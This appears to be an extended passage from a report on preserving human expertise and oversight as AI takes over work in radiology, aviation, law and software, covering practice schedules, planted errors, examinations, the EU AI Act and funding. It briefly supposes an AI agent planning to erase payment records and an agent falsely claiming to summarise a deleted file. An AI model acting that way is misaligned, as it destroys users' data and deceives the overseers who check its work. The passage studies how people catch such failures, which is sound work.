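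Simulators are good at teaching skills. In 2011, Cook and colleagues combined 609 studies of simulation training for health workers. Compared with no training, simulation improved people's technique by about 1.1 standard deviations and patient outcomes by about 0.5. These studies mostly taught people something new, and almost any training looks effective when compared with no training. They don't show how much practice an expert needs to stay good at a task that AI now does. The closest evidence on that comes from pilots, whose recent hand flying predicted their accuracy better than their total experience did.

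Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people should regularly do their work without AI, partly so that an organisation always has someone who understands it. A radiologist could practise on stored scans from patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. The set could include scans the AI had misread, and the radiologist would learn the right answer at once instead of waiting months for a current patient's results.

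The cases would need to vary. In Casner's study, pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when their instruments failed, so rehearsing familiar failures may not prepare people for new ones.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Practice does little for experts who still have the skill but stop using it once they see the AI's answer. One remedy is to have them record their own view before they see it. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment. It is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of measures that make people think at the moment of decision.

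Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of presenting AI advice in 2021 with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than simply showing them the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more.

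Recording a judgement first can also make experts too reluctant to change their minds. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, either from the start or only after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. They did not take longer, which removes a common objection to the method, at least for short readings.

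Recording their own answer first also does not fully protect people from bad advice. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment all made their own estimates before seeing the advice, and wrong advice still sometimes led them to abandon a correct estimate.

The method suits a question with a short answer, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. It is harder to use with an AI agent, because a developer who wrote a complete plan before seeing the agent's would have done much of the work. The developer in the refund example could instead list the records the change should affect and compare the list with the agent's plan. A plan to erase old payment records would then stand out.

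Mitchell and colleagues also suggest prompts at important moments, such as asking reviewers what evidence would change their minds. People will probably answer such questions carelessly if they appear too often. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore proposes letting low-risk, predictable tasks through without interruption and asking for a justification only when the system is uncertain or the stakes are high. This depends on how accurately the system estimates its own uncertainty, and the same paper notes that current models tend to be overconfident.

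### Planted errors

Reviewers of a good AI system rarely see an error, and people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test mammograms into the ordinary work of a breast screening service, where cancers are rare, and radiologists missed about 30% of the test cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed about 12%. A test with many errors to find therefore exaggerates how well people will do at work when errors are rare.

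Airports deal with this problem by using software that adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. Screeners therefore see threat images more often and get immediate feedback. This approach is supported by a 2007 laboratory finding by Wolfe and colleagues that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare targets afterwards.

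An employer could plant known mistakes in an AI system's output in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses them could take a break, move to other work or retrain. They also suggest testing the agent, for instance by asking it to summarise a deleted file and checking whether it admits that it can't.

Planted errors have two weaknesses as a test of oversight. People can plant only the kinds of mistake they know about, and a new model may fail in new ways. Reviewers may also learn to spot the plants by some irrelevant feature and score well without checking properly. Mitchell and colleagues mention this risk as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. In medicine, someone must also keep planted errors out of patients' records.

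### Alternating aided and unaided work

Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between aided and unaided versions of the same task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly suggests that a system should occasionally give people work it could have done itself, just to maintain their skills. The paper's example of keeping them engaged is asking them to list ways a decision might fail.

In two of the colonoscopy studies, doctors alternated between working with and without AI, although neither study was designed to test the effect of alternating. The Polish doctors were already alternating when their unaided detection fell, while the Japanese doctors did not get worse. Neither study compared these doctors with colleagues who always used AI, so we can't tell whether alternating helped in either place.

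A hospital group could settle the question fairly cheaply by randomly assigning some doctors to work without AI one day a week while the rest use it every day, then testing everyone on the same recorded examinations after a year. Using the same recordings would remove the differences between patients that made the Polish result hard to interpret.

Rotation and breaks may also help with tiredness. AI helped the Montreal doctors only early in the day, which suggests that shorter sessions might preserve its benefit. Mitchell and colleagues propose sharing long or high-stakes tasks among several people so that each can rest. But a person who takes over halfway through an agent's task has to work out what it has already done, much as Bainbridge's operators had to.

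### Work chosen for what it teaches

Newcomers who have never had a skill need to learn it before any of this can help them. The Turkish trial showed that a tutor designed to withhold answers could prevent the loss that an ordinary chatbot caused. Employers have a harder problem than schools, because junior employees' work also has to get done.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes software that tracks what each junior can do and sends them tasks slightly beyond that level. At first the AI would share the work or supply a template, then withdraw this help as the junior improved. A trainee radiologist might start with obvious bleeds and full support, move on to faint ones with the AI's marks hidden until the trainee had answered, and finish by reading whole scans alone. The paper presents this as better than having juniors watch an AI agent work. That is plausible, given how little the software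 engineers learned when AI wrote their code, but nobody has yet tested such a system on trainees in a profession.

Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, would have medical trainees sort each task into one of four types:

- **Substitute:** AI does a task that the trainee knows nothing about and cannot check.
- **Aid:** AI supports a trainee who still does the reasoning.
- **Complement:** AI extends the reach of someone who already has the skill.
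- **Non-negotiable:** the trainee learns from a human expert, because the task needs judgement that AI cannot supply or because handing it over would do too much damage to their training.

The same tool can be harmless for one task and damaging for another, so the scheme is more useful than a ban or a general permission. Some guidance is overdue. In a survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5% of graduate medical trainees said they already used AI tools, but 97.1% had received no formal teaching about them.

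However, the scheme relies on trainees to recognize what they don't know, and Tsim and colleagues' evidence suggests that they often can't. In one study of 157 first-year medical students examining simulated patients, 95% to 98% overestimated how well they had done. In another, with 80 student teams, 23% to 74% of diagnoses were correct, while the students' confidence ranged from 71% to 86%. Team discussion narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A supervisor or a short unaided test would be a safer way to decide which tasks a trainee may hand to AI.

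### What aviation regulators achieved

Aviation has more experience than any other field with official efforts to preserve a skill that machines have taken over. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert in January 2013 encouraging pilots to fly by hand. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time.

Three years later, auditors from the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General visited nine airlines for *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). They found that the FAA had not determined whether its alert had led to more hand flying. Meanwhile, new satellite-guided routes were reducing pilots' opportunities to fly by hand. Between 2010 and 2013, seven of the country's ten busiest airports significantly increased their number of such arrival routes.

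The auditors also looked at monitoring, the part of a pilot's job that most resembles overseeing AI. An earlier study of 37 American airline accidents had found monitoring errors in 31. Yet only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed mentioned monitoring specifically. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it, beyond listening for the remarks pilots must make aloud. Regulators of AI oversight may have the same difficulty, since an observer can be unable to tell whether a reviewer is checking carefully.

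The FAA's more detailed later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), says that every pilot on the flight deck should be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand. It recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for hand flying on ordinary flights and check their policies against training and safety data. The guidance has no legal force, so the FAA was still recommending practice on ordinary flights, without requiring it, almost ten years after its first alert.

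The studies of pilots support practice, but the auditors' findings call into question whether advice leads to any practice. The American nuclear rule on minimum shifts avoids that uncertainty because an inspector can count shifts. A medical regulator could likewise require doctors to do a minimum number of unaided readings a year, although a count would not show how carefully they had done them.

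### Examinations without AI

A licensing examination taken without AI would at least show that a new professional once had the skill. There is some evidence that examination scores are related to how patients fare. Gray and colleagues (2024) studied 6,898 newly trained American hospital doctors and found that patients of those in the top quarter of certification scores were 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during training did not predict deaths.

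This is a correlation, and high scorers may differ from low scorers in other ways. The study also doesn't show that sitting an examination improves people. But it does suggest that a profession would lose useful information if it relied on supervisors' impressions or let candidates use AI throughout the examination, which would hide what they know.

An examination for people who will oversee AI would ideally have two parts. In the first, candidates would do the work alone, and in the second, they would review AI output that contained some errors. A candidate who passed only the first would have the knowledge but defer to the AI's output, and would need different training from one who failed both.

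Examinations at the start of a career cannot detect skills that fade later, but regular checks can, only if they test those skills. Airline pilots have frequent simulator sessions, yet some captains in Haslbeck's study still fell short of the licence standard when they flew by hand. Professionals may also resist regular checks. American specialists have campaigned for years against having to renew their certification, largely because of the fees and time involved.

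### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents certain serious risks.

Article 14 puts a matching duty on the companies that make these systems. In the text published by the European Commission, they must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement may be too weak, because a radiologist can know that people defer to machines and still miss a bleed that the tool did not mark.

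The Act does not define how much competence is "necessary" or specify how anyone should test it. Article 26 lets organisations decide how to arrange their staff and resources. A hospital could therefore appoint qualified radiologists, give them a course on the tool, and comply without finding out how well they read scans unaided. Courts or technical standards may supply these details. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers how AI developers manage quality.

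Neither duty applies yet. The EU postponed both in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

| Duty | Applies to | Date, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | AI in regulated products, such as most medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
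| Article 4, on AI literacy | All organisations that provide or use AI systems | In force, in a weaker form |

The same regulation softened the rule on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support" its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union gives the burden on smaller companies as one reason. That is a fair concern for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but the change also removes a rule that regulators might have used to demand evidence of competence outside the high-risk categories, which usually don't cover a programmer who supervises a coding agent.

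### Training posts and public evaluators

Unaided practice and better courses cannot help people who never get a first job. Someone has to cover the gap between what a junior costs the firm and what the junior earns for it. In the earlier law-firm example, AI widened that gap by $85,000 per junior. A subsidy of that size would restore the firm's old incentive to train, and subsidizing 1,000 posts would cost $85 million.

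Governments already pay for professional training where they consider it a public good. In the United States, the Medicare health programme helps teaching hospitals pay to train doctors, although since 1997 Congress has limited the number of posts it supports. The money protects training that hospitals might otherwise cut, but the limit shows that budgets can determine the size of a profession that depends on public funds.

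Since 2017, Britain has made large employers pay a training levy of 0.5% of their wage bill, which those in England can recover by training apprentices. Apprenticeship starts in England fell from about 495,000 in the year before the levy took full effect to about 376,000 in the year after. Other rules changed at the same time, so the levy may not be the only cause. But many employers spent the money on courses for existing staff, including managers. A fund meant to produce new evaluators would need to pay only for training beginners, and might hold back part of the money until they passed a test unaided.

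Public bodies can also employ evaluators directly. The UK's AI Security Institute does this for advanced AI systems, and a health service could keep a similar team for diagnostic tools. The team could use stored scans to test each tool before hospitals buy it and every year afterwards. This work would also maintain skills that employers no longer pay for.

These bodies must compete for staff with AI companies that can pay far more, and governments can close them. The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it independent technical advice, then stopped funding it in 1995. Fees from AI developers may provide more stable funding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and an evaluation body could do the same, provided that the developers had no say in its findings.

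### What practice costs, and who pays

Practising on real patients could mean missing some of their cancers. Suppose a screening service examines 10,000 women, 60 of whom have breast cancer, and reads one in ten mammograms without AI. If the share of cancers found is 6.7 percentage points lower without AI, as in the Swedish trial, the service would miss an extra 0.4 cancers, or about one for every 25,000 women screened.

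The practice might make up for the cancers lost to unaided reading. Suppose the tool misses 30% of cancers, as in the earlier example of joint detection. It would then miss about 16 cancers among the women whose mammograms are read with AI. If practice raised the share of those 16 that radiologists find by even 2.5 percentage points, the service would gain as many cancers as it lost. A better tool would make the practice less worthwhile, because unaided reading would miss more cancers relative to reading with AI, and radiologists would have fewer of the tool's misses to catch.

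However, the women who bear the risk are not necessarily the ones who benefit, and few would volunteer to be screened without AI so that a doctor can practise. Radiologists can avoid this problem by practising on stored scans, or by reading each new scan alone and then again with AI. Doctors who perform colonoscopies have fewer options. They can watch recordings, but to practise with the camera they would have to examine a patient without AI, and repeating the examination with AI would prolong the procedure.

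The main drawback of the safer methods is the time they take. An hour of practice a week is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, so a hospital group with 40 radiologists would lose the equivalent of one full-time radiologist. The group would pay for this at first, then pass at least part of the cost on to patients, insurers or taxpayers. A law firm would pass the cost on to clients, who might prefer a cheaper firm that skipped the practice.

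Voluntary schemes are therefore likely to be least effective where competition is strongest and, if Gan and Gan's model is right, where the tool is best. A requirement on every firm would at least prevent careful employers from losing business to careless ones.

Employers could monitor reviewers by tracking how long they take, how often they disagree with the AI and which planted errors they miss. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Some pilots already avoid hand flying because they fear that monitoring will expose their mistakes. Reviewers who expect punishment for scoring badly without AI help would likewise have a reason to practise less where anyone can see.

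An outside body could hold the individual results and give the employer only team totals. American aviation has a similar arrangement for safety reports, which pilots have been able to send confidentially to NASA since 1976. But the employer would not know which reviewers needed retraining, so the outside body would have to tell those reviewers directly and either trust or require them to retrain.

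### Signs of decline to watch for

An organisation can start measuring before it knows which remedies work. Several of the possible measurements come from Mitchell and colleagues' list, and each is ambiguous on its own.

| Measurement | Warning sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided score on a fixed set of cases | New professionals score lower than earlier ones did at the same stage | A change in who enters the profession |
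| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | It falls while unaided scores hold steady | Plants that have become harder to spot |
| Time spent on each review | It falls while the work gets longer or more complex | Better tools for reviewing |
| How often reviewers disagree with the AI | It falls faster than the AI's error rate | Reviewers who used to object too often |
| Unaided score after a week of practice | It stays low | Too little practice, or the wrong kind |
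| Beginners who start, and who pass an unaided test | Either number falls | A profession that needs fewer people |

The first two work best together, because the unaided score helps distinguish lost skill from inattention. If radiologists catch fewer planted errors but still read scans well unaided, more practice at reading them is unlikely to solve the problem.

Planted errors also make it possible to measure *q*, the share of the AI's mistakes that a person catches. The radiologist in the earlier example met only about three such mistakes a year, but planting 50 more would give the hospital a usable number. The margin of error on the measured rate is roughly

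margin = 1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n)

where *n* is the number of planted errors. For someone who catches 80% of 50, the margin is 11 percentage points either way, too wide to tell a good year from a bad one. For a team of 20 people with 50 each, it is about 2.5 points, or somewhat more if they all see the same cases. The method can therefore detect a decline in a department long before it can fairly judge an individual.

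To detect a change between generations, a profession would have to test people at the same career stage in different years on the same secret set of cases, and test older colleagues alongside them each time. Suppose radiologists five years into their careers find 80% of bleeds in 2026, and those at the same stage in 2036 find 74%. If the scores of radiologists who trained before AI also fall by six points over the decade, the cause probably affects everyone, as deskilling would. If the older group's scores hold steady, the 2036 group probably never learned as much as the 2026 group did.

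Such comparisons need records kept for years. Article 26 requires organisations to keep a high-risk AI system's logs for at least six months, which is long enough to investigate an accident but far too short to reveal a slow decline. Test results from 2026 will be most valuable in the 2030s, when a profession without them will have nothing to compare its new members with.
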